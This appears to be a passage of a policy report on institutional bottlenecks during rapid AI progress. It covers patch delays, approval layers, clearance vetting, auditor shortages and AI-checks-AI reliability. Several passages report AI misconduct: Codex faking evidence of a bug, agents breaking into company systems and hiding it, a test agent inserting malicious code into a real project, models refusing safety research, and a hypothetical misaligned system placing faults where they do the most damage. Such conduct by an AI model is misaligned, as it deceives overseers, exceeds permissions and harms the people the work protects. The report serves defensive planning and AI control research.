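| Executing | Technicians install the patch while nurses check patients in person | Some, because software can install itself, but the ward still needs extra nurses |

Suppose the whole process takes 60 days: 10 to notice the problem, 10 to assign responsibility, 20 to consult, 5 to authorize and 15 to execute. If AI cuts noticing to one day and consulting to 12, the process still takes 43 days. Departments still spend 10 days assigning responsibility, which is now nearly a quarter of the total.

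An institution that decides slowly can still have a large capacity if it works on many decisions at once. But a board that settles each proposal in an hour makes only 120 decisions a year if it meets monthly and has time for 10 proposals per meeting. If AI raises the number of good proposals from 10 to 30 a month, the queue will grow by 20 a month, and after six months a new proposal will wait about a year. The board could approve proposals in batches, but then each would get less attention.

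### Approval layers in grantmaking

Cotra thinks Open Philanthropy's two to four layers of approval would not work for a billion-dollar commitment to AI labor. They suit ordinary grants, where a mistake costs a small part of the budget and the grantmaker can often wait a few weeks. This purchase would be a single large bet, and the foundation might have to make it before anyone had much evidence of what the AI could do.

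Extra layers of approval stop bad proposals as well as good ones. Suppose each layer takes a week and independently approves 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones.

| Layers | Time | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 weeks | 64% | 9% |
| 4 | 4 weeks | 41% | 0.8% |

Four layers make sense if a bad grant could do serious harm, but less so if the main danger is missing a good one. Four weeks is also about 15% of a six-month crunch time. In practice, senior staff often trust the recommendation they receive, so the layers are not independent, and extra ones probably stop fewer proposals, good or bad, than the table shows.

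Better analysis would help the people at each layer tell good proposals from bad ones. If 90% of the good proposals were approved at each layer, 66% of them would get through four layers instead of 41%. But someone would still need the authority to commit a billion dollars.

### Who decides on AI security in the US government

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the US government had to make several large decisions quickly. President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity eight weeks later, on June 2.

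Drafting the order does not seem to have caused the last 11 days of that delay, so an AI system that drafted it faster would not have shortened them. The signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22 (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The White House had seemed ready to sign in late May and had invited AI executives, but it abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Horizon cites reporting that David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, intervened to delay an earlier version.

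The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, divides the work among many offices.

| Task | Who leads | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Direct civilian agencies to strengthen their defenses | CISA | July 2 |
| Protect classified and military systems | Committee on National Security Systems, Department of War | July 2 |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | July 2 |
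| Look for grant money for AI tools that find flaws | Office of Management and Budget | July 2 |
| Expand cybersecurity hiring | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 |
| Measure AI models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary system for early government access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 |

A companion memorandum, NSPM-11, divides national security work on AI among several agencies. According to Horizon, the NSA co-leads a joint strategy for managing AI risks, the Department of Energy supports plans for high-security computing, and the director of national intelligence leads on intelligence about foreign AI. The State Department helps write a strategy for working with allies.

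Spreading the work across offices makes sense because the Treasury knows the banks, the NSA knows how foreign hackers operate, and no single office could quickly learn what all the others know. But each additional office adds to the consultation required. The three agencies that measure models' hacking abilities must consult three more offices, and six offices make 15 pairs that could disagree. The order limits this problem for one important question by letting the NSA's director decide which models are powerful enough for early government access.

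Coordinating the rest is harder. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to oversee the government's response to new cyber problems, but according to Lawfare, it is unclear whether that office was leading the response to Mythos. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reports that the White House said in late November it was reorganizing its cyber operations and policymaking after a change of leadership. The new structure may make responsibility clearer, but agencies could lose time while they learn who decides what.

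### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would validate software flaws and help decide which patches should come first. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, 12 days late. Six weeks is still quick for a new government program, and using an existing system probably helped.

That system is VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs for reporting vulnerabilities and coordinating their disclosure. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), automated tools and AI rank the reports VINCE receives, and analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center decide which need coordinated disclosure. The software's makers and users then get information about the flaw and the fix.

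The Gold Eagle clearinghouse can help companies notice a dangerous flaw and agree on who should handle it. It mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix flaws, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A power company that learns of a flaw from Gold Eagle must still authorize and carry out the repair.

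At the launch, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and prioritizing flaws, but gave no numbers. By September 3, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley Rein, still described the program as ramping up. As of early December, there appear to be no published figures for how many flaws it has validated or how many patches it has sped up. Anthropic's dashboard, by contrast, gives counts for each stage from discovery to patch.

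Experts disagreed about whether the clearinghouse was worth having. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that checking findings and removing duplicates before they reach maintainers would be valuable. But she said that the CERT Coordination Center lacked the money for enough analysts and that reports could wait weeks or months. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the software security company Corridor, saw no need for a new body and wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thought concern about validating AI findings was a bit outdated, since organizations had become much better at it. He thought the government had a more important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it.

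Lorenc's point fits the results of Anthropic's scans, where most of the findings that reviewers checked were real but far fewer led to patches. The government may also know which flaws foreign hackers are likely to use, and can tell an overstretched hospital which five patches to install first.

Companies have their own reasons to hesitate before joining. A 2015 law protects them from some lawsuits when they share cyber threat information, but it was due to expire on September 30, 2026. A company deciding in early September could not know whether it would still be protected in October. Moussouris also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers.

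The government moves faster where one agency already has the power to give orders. On Tuesday, October 27, CISA gave federal agencies until Thursday to deal with flaws that attackers were already exploiting in PHP, a programming language behind many websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). It did so only days after news that the head of its vulnerability response was leaving (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). Some agencies may have missed the deadline, but nobody had to spend those two days arguing about who could set it.

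### Why operators wait to install patches

Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. The wolfSSL maintainers needed 13 days to produce their fix, so in many cases installation probably takes longer than all the steps before it.

Attackers need much less time. Cybersecurity Dive reports that AI can now help them write an attack within minutes of learning about a flaw. It also cites a finding from the security company Mandiant that attacks came seven days before patches on average. Operators also need ways to protect themselves from flaws that are attacked before a patch exists.

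Some of the wait comes from rules and contracts. North American reliability standards require electric utilities to check at least every 35 days for new security patches for their important control systems. Utilities then have 35 more days to install each relevant patch or write a plan to reduce the risk another way. A utility can therefore follow the rules and leave a flaw open for 70 days, or longer if it has a plan. Hospitals often wait for the manufacturer to confirm that a patch will not interfere with a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally does not need to review changes that only improve a device's security, so faster FDA reviews would do little to shorten this delay.

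Before new software can run on a US military network, an official must formally accept the risk, which often takes months. Buying the software can take much longer. *Coding Defense Solutions on the Fly with AI* (Lavelle, 2025) describes a Navy aviator's request for a flight-planning tool. Lavelle, a Navy engineer, received the request at 9:04 one morning and sent back a working application at 12:40, with more than 5,000 lines of AI-written code. Buying such a tool through the normal process would have taken several years and millions of dollars.

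The comparison makes AI look slightly better than it is, because a first version is not a finished product with long-term support. Lavelle also needed 30 automated tests to trust the code, when five would have been enough for code written without AI. But the example fits Lavelle's forecast that security approval would become the main bottleneck once the military was producing hundreds of prototypes. Software that controls an aircraft in flight goes through an even longer certification process.

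Two incidents show the risks of delaying software updates and of installing them immediately. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts, 59 days after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and some hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, so a hospital that had tested it for two hours before installing it would have avoided the crashes.

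How long operators should wait before installing a patch depends on how quickly attackers move. Suppose an attack and an outage do equal damage, 1% of patches would cause an outage, and early users discover nearly all the faulty ones within three days. If attackers hit 0.1% of unpatched operators each day, waiting three days is worthwhile because it adds a 0.3% risk of attack and removes most of the 1% risk of an outage. Waiting 30 days is too long because it adds a risk of about 3%. If AI raises the daily risk of attack to 1%, even three days is too long because it also adds about 3%.

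Waiting also does little good unless someone uses the time. For example, a utility gets some protection from delaying a patch for a month if it spends that month testing the patch on spare equipment.

### The Moderna vaccine

Moderna and its government partners settled the genetic sequence of the company's Covid-19 vaccine on January 13, 2020, and the FDA authorized emergency use 340 days later, on December 18. Broken into stages, the wait looks less like a clear case of an institution delaying a finished defense.

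| Stage in 2020 | Days | Share of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| January 13 to March 16: making and testing the first doses, preparing the first trial | 63 | 19% |
| March 16 to July 27: early trials of safety and dose, preparing the large trial | 133 | 39% |
| July 27 to November 30: large trial with about 30,000 people | 126 | 37% |
| November 30 to December 18: FDA review and authorization | 18 | 5% |

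Moderna asked for authorization on November 30. The FDA checked the data, held a public meeting of outside advisers on December 17 and gave its answer the next day. An instant answer would have shortened the whole wait by 5%.

Manufacturing accounts for little of the time before authorization. Moderna had made the first batch for human trials by February 7, which was 25 days after it settled the sequence. It prepared for large-scale production while the trials were still running, partly because the US government was willing to pay before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. In August the government agreed to buy 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion. Supply became a serious limit after authorization, and some American adults were not eligible for any Covid-19 vaccine until April 2021.

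Institutions also affected how long the trials took. The FDA wanted about two months of safety data after the final dose for at least half of the participants. Regulators could in principle have allowed a trial that deliberately infected volunteers, which might have measured protection sooner. These were decisions about how much evidence to require and what risks to accept. The 5% understates the influence of institutions because it measures only the last decision.

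Even 18 days matter in a pandemic. Covid-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day in December 2020. Earlier authorization could have saved only some of them, because doses were scarce and took weeks to provide full protection.

Someone who blamed the whole delay on the FDA's final review would have tried to speed up the wrong stage. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra describes a similar problem in arguments about the speed of AI progress. She says that people who expect slow change often rely on a general sense that bottlenecks always turn up, while people who expect fast change reply that each specific bottleneck they examine lowers the maximum speed, but not to today's pace. Timing each stage, as in the table, would give both sides specific durations to argue about.

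### Agreements that people have to accept

Some decisions get much of their value from the slow process of making them. One example is Cotra's US-China agreement, which people would still have to discuss and ratify. It would work only if both governments kept to it, and they would be more likely to do so if their own officials had argued over the terms and their legislatures had been able to object.

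Ratification can use up most of a short crunch time. The United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, on April 8, 2010, after about a year of negotiation. The US Senate approved it on December 22, and it took effect the following February, ten months after signing. Having AI produce a perfect draft on the first day would not have shortened those ten months.

Governments can go faster when their leaders want to. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The US Senate approved it in September, and it came into force on October 10, less than three months after the talks opened. But the three countries had been discussing a ban on and off for years, and the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had frightened all of them.

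Institutions that decide quickly may also hear objections too late. If the Commerce Department had consulted more before imposing export controls on Anthropic's models in June, it might have learned that its order would cut off American defenders too. But more consultation would also have left the bypass in Claude Fable 5's safeguards open for longer.

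## Whether AI can do the reviewing, vetting and deciding itself

The shortages of reviewers, experts, trusted staff and decision-makers would matter much less if AI could safely do their jobs. The obstacle is a dilemma Cotra described to 80,000 Hours. Checking everything the AI systems do slows defenders down, but leaving their work unchecked gives power to systems that may not be trustworthy.

Cotra proposes combining several methods until people have good reason to rely on the output, such as interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and control (limiting and monitoring a system so that it can do little damage even if it is misaligned). She adds that a misaligned system would have a motive to undermine work that helps people think clearly, because they might then notice the misalignment. Reviewing other AI systems' work is an obvious example of such work.

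### When review is worth its cost

Defenders can leave some output unchecked. Review pays only if

Chance of an error × cost of an error > cost of review

Outside firms rejected about 6% of the Claude findings they had reviewed by November, and Contrast Security estimates that a check costs about $36. A false bug report that wastes an hour of a maintainer's time costs about $72 at the same rate of pay. Sending a report unchecked therefore loses about $4 on average (6% of $72), so a $36 check isn't worth it. But if a patch for a hospital's patient monitors also had a 6% chance of a fault, and a fault would do $1 million of damage, the expected loss would be $60,000, far more than the cost of a week of a specialist's time.

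This calculation assumes that review catches the error and takes no time. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes a case where review probably caught very little. Microsoft had engineers in China maintain US government cloud systems, while "digital escorts" in the United States formally entered their changes, often without understanding them. According to an industry tracker cited in the article, the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first known attack fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. Even a short wait for review can now give attackers time to exploit a flaw.

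The rule also gives the wrong answer when companies do not pay for all the damage their mistakes cause, a problem Catalini and colleagues warn about. Suppose an error does $3,000 of damage and the company must pay a tenth of it. At a 6% error rate, the company expects to lose $18 on each unchecked output, so it will not pay $36 for a check, even though the total expected damage is $180.

Defenders need human review even to measure the AI's error rate. If people check n randomly chosen outputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one patch in 1,000 is faulty, they would have to check about 3,000 patches and find no errors. At four hours per patch, that is 12,000 hours, or about six people working for a year, and they may need a new sample for the next model.

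Even a well-measured error rate is little help in predicting the damage from deliberate errors, because a misaligned system can choose where to put them. For example, suppose an AI system writes 1,000 patches, one of them faulty. Ten are for power grid software, where a fault would cost $10 million, and the rest are for programs where it would cost $100. If the fault falls at random, the expected damage is about $100,000. If the system puts it in the power grid software, the damage is $10 million. People should therefore keep reviewing the outputs where an error would do the most damage, however reliable the system has been.

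### Evidence that a computer can check

Formal proofs come closest to avoiding Cotra's dilemma, because a computer can check every step and nobody has to trust the system that wrote them.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. After Andrew Wiles announced the original proof in 1993, reviewers found a gap that took about a year to repair. In October 2026 Axiom Math announced its computer-checked version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up about 15,000 pages in its human form. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, finished it in 24 days.

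People can quickly check that a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem means what they intended. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number above 2.

Software is harder to describe. Someone might ask for a proof that a sorting program returns its list in order. A program that always returned an empty list would pass, because nobody asked for proof that it keeps the items. For power grid software, the list of requirements is much longer, and it takes people who know the grid to say whether anything is missing. Adding more AI checkers does not remove this problem because, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out, they would still judge the software against a specification that they did not write and cannot question.

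A reproducible test case is weaker evidence than a proof but much easier to get. Defenders have to run it themselves, though. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which change to a program had introduced a bug. Codex named one and supplied a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu repeated the test by hand and found that Codex had faked the evidence by building an artificial environment to produce the failure. The next change Codex named was the right one, and Luu still found the agent a huge time saver.

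Catalini and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs and digital signatures, which let a computer confirm which model produced an output and what tools it used. These records could show where a test ran, but not whether it was the right test. No computer check exists for many defensive outputs. For example, nobody can formally prove that a vaccine is safe in people or that a country will keep to a treaty.

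### AI systems that check each other

Where there is no proof or test, defenders can ask a second AI system to check the first. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10% of errors. Together they miss only 1% if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail on the same outputs. Between these extremes,

Share both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is the share each checker misses and ρ is the correlation between their failures.

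| Correlation | Errors both checkers miss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | Fully independent checkers |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | Average among ten open-weight AI judges |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | Average among three leading AI judges |
| 1 | 10% | Checkers that always fail together |

The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). Hossain and colleagues had AI judges pick the better of two responses, then compared the picks with trusted answers. The ten open-weight judges used five models that anyone can download, each with two kinds of instructions. The three leading judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

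Adding more judges helps less when their judgments are correlated. By a standard formula, n judges provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between judges. The ten open-weight judges provide as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones, and the three leading judges as much as about 1.4. The value approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so at a correlation of 0.56, no number of judges would provide more evidence than about 1.8 independent ones. The formula doesn't measure how often the majority is right.

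*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss. Its nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If they had failed independently, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item in the whole test.

Better models may make the problem worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of the trend. People may therefore come to rely on AI checkers just as the checkers become more likely to miss the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds more similar errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But buying a checker from another company may no longer help much, because errors were about as correlated between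 companies as within one among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested.

Some of this correlation could come from mistakes in the answer keys. When a key is wrong, accurate judges all disagree with it and appear to fail together. If 4% of the key's answers were wrong and each judge independently made real mistakes on 4% of items, the measured correlation would be about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key barely changed their result for the ten open-weight judges. But those judges made many more errors, so the finding may not apply to the leading models.

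Tests with planted errors avoid much of this problem. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes a test with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. When a different model did one of the two reviews, the share rose to 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than its independence. The experiment was small and its models are no longer the best, but even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

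Studies of AI-written code also find that combining models helps less than it would if the models failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. But *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems and found that voting gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and that no combination beat the best single model.

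Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checking can create false confidence because AI systems share errors. In their model, cheap AI checks make more tasks appear affordable to verify, so the measured share of verified work can hold steady while the work drifts further from what people wanted. The measurements support much of this warning, but they don't show that AI checking is useless. At an error correlation of 0.56, adding a second checker cuts the share of errors missed from 10% to 6%. A defender who assumed the two checkers' errors were independent would expect 1% and would be overconfident.

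Defenders could choose checkers that fail in different ways. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports better accuracy when more weight goes to checkers that are more independent of the model they check. Hossain and colleagues roughly doubled the independent evidence from six leading judges by adding five weaker open-weight ones. Yet the enlarged group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Adding variety can therefore reduce accuracy if it means using worse models. None of these tests included misaligned systems that deliberately cover for each other.

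### AI in security clearance processing

AI can also save time by preparing decisions that people still make. In June 2026 an official at DCSA, the US security clearance agency, said AI could cut parts of vetting from "months to hours" (Defense One, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, 2026). AI would make many small decisions and assemble the evidence, and a senior analyst would reach the conclusion. The official did not say which AI systems the agency would use.

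How much sooner people could start work depends on which parts of vetting AI speeds up. An average Top Secret case takes 243 days. If investigations were instant, it would still take 146 days, 126 of them for adjudication. If AI also halved adjudication time, the total would fall to 83 days.

Adjudicators might take a while to reach that point. Suppose they receive and decide 100 cases a day and have 12,600 waiting, so each applicant waits 126 days. If better files let them decide 125 a day, clearing the queue would take more than 16 months. At 200 a day, it would take about four months.

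DCSA aims to become a "data-driven analytics organization" within 24 months, which may be too late if crunch time starts sooner. Defense One notes that the government's wider effort to modernize vetting has had repeated delays and cost overruns. The law firm Tully Rinckey questions how much AI will help, according to National Defense Magazine's *Law Firm Skeptical AI Can Help Speed Up Security Clearances*.

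Having a human make the final decision makes sense under the rule for when review is worthwhile. Wrongly approving a spy could do so much damage that a few hours of an analyst's time is worth spending even if the AI system is rarely wrong.

### Evidence on whether to trust AI agents

OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

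These rates are high enough to save a lot of time, because researchers can often see when an agent has failed and do the task themselves. A failed review is harder to notice, because a checker that misses an error gives the same verdict it would give a sound patch.

By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The Rundown AI notes that the measure depends partly on ratings by Claude, so any bias in Claude's judgment could affect the result.

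Capable agents have also behaved badly. In August OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into the company's systems during internal tests and sometimes tried to hide what they did, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026). OpenAI disclosed more serious cases in October.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a cybersecurity test in July. The institute then reviewed 122 test runs across seven models. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, according to Lagonsin's *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026). In October the institute published an analysis of why the model, Claude Mythos 5, had done this.

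The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters, so the incidents are not a measure of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. An earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, was more reassuring. It tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. But two of the models often refused to help with the research, which would also slow defenders down. All this work took place before the July incident, and newer models may behave differently.

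Even rare misconduct can matter when agents make many decisions. If they made 100,000 a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious misconduct, defenders would face an incident about every ten days. OpenAI acknowledges that test conditions never perfectly match real use, so it wants to follow testing with limited, monitored releases in which people can intervene, pause the system or undo a release.

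### How far AI can replace each input

AI can already replace a lot of routine review, but much less of the authority to make decisions.

| Human input | What AI can do now | What would let it do more |
|---|---|---|
| Review capacity | Run tests, verify formal proofs, and screen low-stakes work | Checkers with few shared errors, measured on work like the defender's |
| Domain experts | Solve and check many problems with definite answers | A record of correct predictions where results take longer |
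| Trusted personnel | Check records and prepare files for a human decision | Evidence that AI misses no more risky applicants than people do |
| Institutional decision capacity | Analyze options, draft documents, and take routine actions within set limits | Rules that delegate more decisions and say who answers for them |

An AI checker saves reviewers' time only if it can clear outputs without a person looking at them. A checker that only raises objections is safer, but it adds to the human workload. Defenders can reasonably let AI clear work when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, and have people review the rest. Better AI would then expand review capacity without replacing all human review.

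AI now sometimes corrects experts on problems with definite answers. It could eventually build a similar record on vaccine designs if it correctly predicted the results of many trials before they ended. Alignment researchers have no equivalent trial for AI systems that do not exist yet, so experts will probably be hardest to replace in alignment research.

An agency could sometimes avoid waiting for an outside expert's clearance by giving secret evidence to an AI system instead. The agency would then have to trust the system with the evidence and find someone able to judge its conclusions. After the incidents of 2026, many agencies would probably want to vet the system as thoroughly as they would the expert.

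Institutions can let AI act alone where they can undo its decisions. The Cipher Brief similarly distinguishes patching an isolated system from choosing targets for a lethal strike. It argues that when the person at the end of a process cannot really check the AI's work, more of the responsibility belongs to those who decided what the system could do.

In an everyday example from Anthropic, described by The Rundown AI, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Anthropic could let Claude deploy such repairs itself, as long as engineers could quickly reverse them. But if the law requires an official to approve a vaccine, a health agency cannot give that decision to an AI system, however good the system's judgment, until legislators change the law.

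## What a late surge of AI labor can achieve with the people in place

AI systems can take over some of the checking, but as long as the rest requires people, defenders may have to hire more staff after crunch time has begun. How much the new staff contribute depends on how soon they can start and how long crunch time lasts.

### Output over a limited window

In any month, useful output is the smaller of what AI produces and what people can check. Over a window of W months, the total is

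Useful output = min(A₁, R₁) + min(A₂, R₂) + … + min(A_W, R_W)

where A is the number of outputs AI produces in a month and R is the number reviewers can check. The formula gives unchecked output no value, which is too harsh for low-stakes work but reasonable for a patch to power grid software.

Suppose the window lasts 12 months and AI produces 10,000 outputs a month. The defender has 100 reviewers, who each check 20 outputs a month.

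| Staffing | Checked per month, months 1–8 | Checked per month, months 9–12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 reviewers throughout | 2,000 | 2,000 | 24,000 |
| 100 more hired on the first day, with an eight-month lead time | 2,000 | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| 200 reviewers ready on the first day | 4,000 | 4,000 | 48,000 |

Doubling AI output to 20,000 a month would not change any of these totals. Having twice as many reviewers ready at the start would double the total, but hiring the extra reviewers late would bring only a third of that gain.

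As long as AI produces more than people can check, late hiring brings 1 − (lead time / window) of the gain, or none if the lead time is longer than the window.

| Lead time | 6-month window | 12-month window | 24-month window | 10-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 75% | 88% | 98% |
| 8 months | 0% | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 14 months | 0% | 0% | 42% | 88% |

The three lead times are roughly how long it takes to complete a fast government hire, a Top Secret clearance, and a slow hire and clearance combined. With a 14-month lead time, late hiring doesn't help in a window of a year or less, but it is nearly as good as early hiring in a ten-year window.

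Hiring late can even reduce output, because someone has to train the new staff. If training takes a fifth of the existing reviewers' time for eight months, they do 3,200 fewer checks. In a 12-month window, the new reviewers more than make up for this by checking 8,000 outputs. In a nine-month window, they would check only 2,000, so the defender would do better not to hire them.

Hesitation adds to the lead time. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin imagined a foundation hesitating for a long time because it feared spending billions of dollars on a false alarm. Waiting two months before hiring would cut the late-hiring total from 32,000 to 28,000.

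The delay matters less if AI output takes time to build up. Suppose output starts at 500 a month and doubles every month until it reaches 10,000. Extra reviewers would then add nothing in the first three months, and hiring them late would bring 44% of the possible gain instead of 33%.

Cotra's advice for crunch time fits this arithmetic: focus on work that pays off quickly rather than on projects with long lead times.

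### Several plans for the same specialists

The example assumes that the first 100 reviewers stay where they are. But cyberdefense, biodefense, alignment research, model evaluation and company audits draw on overlapping groups of people. If three plans each rely on the same 100 specialists, each may look well staffed, but together they have 100 people rather than 300.

People who test AI models would be needed in a wide range of crises. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy lists the skills the government would need in each of seven hypothetical crises. All seven lists include model evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and six include foundational safety research. The institute also warns that federal agencies, which mostly hire separately, could compete for the same people during a crisis.

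Suppose 40 of the 100 reviewers leave on the first day to audit AI companies. The defender immediately hires 100 replacements, who can't start reviewing for eight months. The total checked for the year is 22,400, which is less than the original team would have checked without new staff. The 40 may do more good as auditors, but a plan that counts their work in both places overstates how much they can do.

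*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that information security audits can draw on an established industry of penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. There is no comparable industry for judging whether a model is aligned.

### The December 2026 auditor deadlines

Demand for these specialists can rise within weeks. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met the White House's AI task force and set dates for commitments they had made in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

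| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

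The companies had 28 days to find both an internal team and an outside auditor, which need people with similar skills. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that has no staff available until spring.

Some of the demand for outside evaluators already existed. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In November, METR also became one of OpenAI's four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that OpenAI presents those agreements as fulfilling its commitments to the White House, but that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's earlier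 promise of employee-level access.

*Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) puts the METR team at six people. If all six companies wanted a team that size, they would need 36 people. Companies this rich can easily pay that many, but the main obstacle is finding people who are both expert and independent, and money does not remove it. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. This rules out many of the people who know a company's models best, unless they leave and sell their shares.

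Some may distrust even people who meet such rules. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading AI companies. METR says it takes no money from those companies, but the field is so small that personal ties are common. For example, a lead investigator of an incident involving OpenAI is married to someone who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

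Large contractors could supply more staff. Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients, although its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance. More auditors would not solve every problem, however. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes short testing windows and limited access. One interviewee blamed these limits on evaluators' need to stay on good terms with the companies.

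New laws could add to the demand. Illinois passed an auditing requirement in July 2026. A bill in Massachusetts would go further by requiring yearly compliance audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risks about every four months. Irwin concludes that there are not enough people with the right skills for a system that demanding. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, told Irwin that the problem could probably be overcome, but that it would take a concerted effort.

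### Less checking or more time

Lateness would matter less if AI output came to need less checking. If, from the seventh month on, better evidence halved the time each check takes, the original 100 reviewers would check 36,000 outputs in the year, compared with 32,000 with late hiring and no improvement.

Faster checking also makes late hiring more valuable. With both, the total would be 52,000 checks, so the new reviewers would add 16,000 instead of 8,000. Defenders would still need to show that the shorter checks were safe, which takes reviewers' time.

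A slowdown in AI development would also help. Over ten years, the defender in the example would lose only about 3% of the total by hiring late.

Shorter delays are also useful. Cotra mentions the possibility of gaining only two months. Adding two months to the end of the 12-month window would raise the late-hiring total from 32,000 checks to 40,000, because all 200 reviewers would be working by then. Without the new reviewers, the same two months would add only 4,000 checks.

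But defenders cannot safely plan on a slowdown. Competing companies and governments would have to agree to one, or someone would have to impose it, and either could take up much of the window.

### What emergencies can speed up

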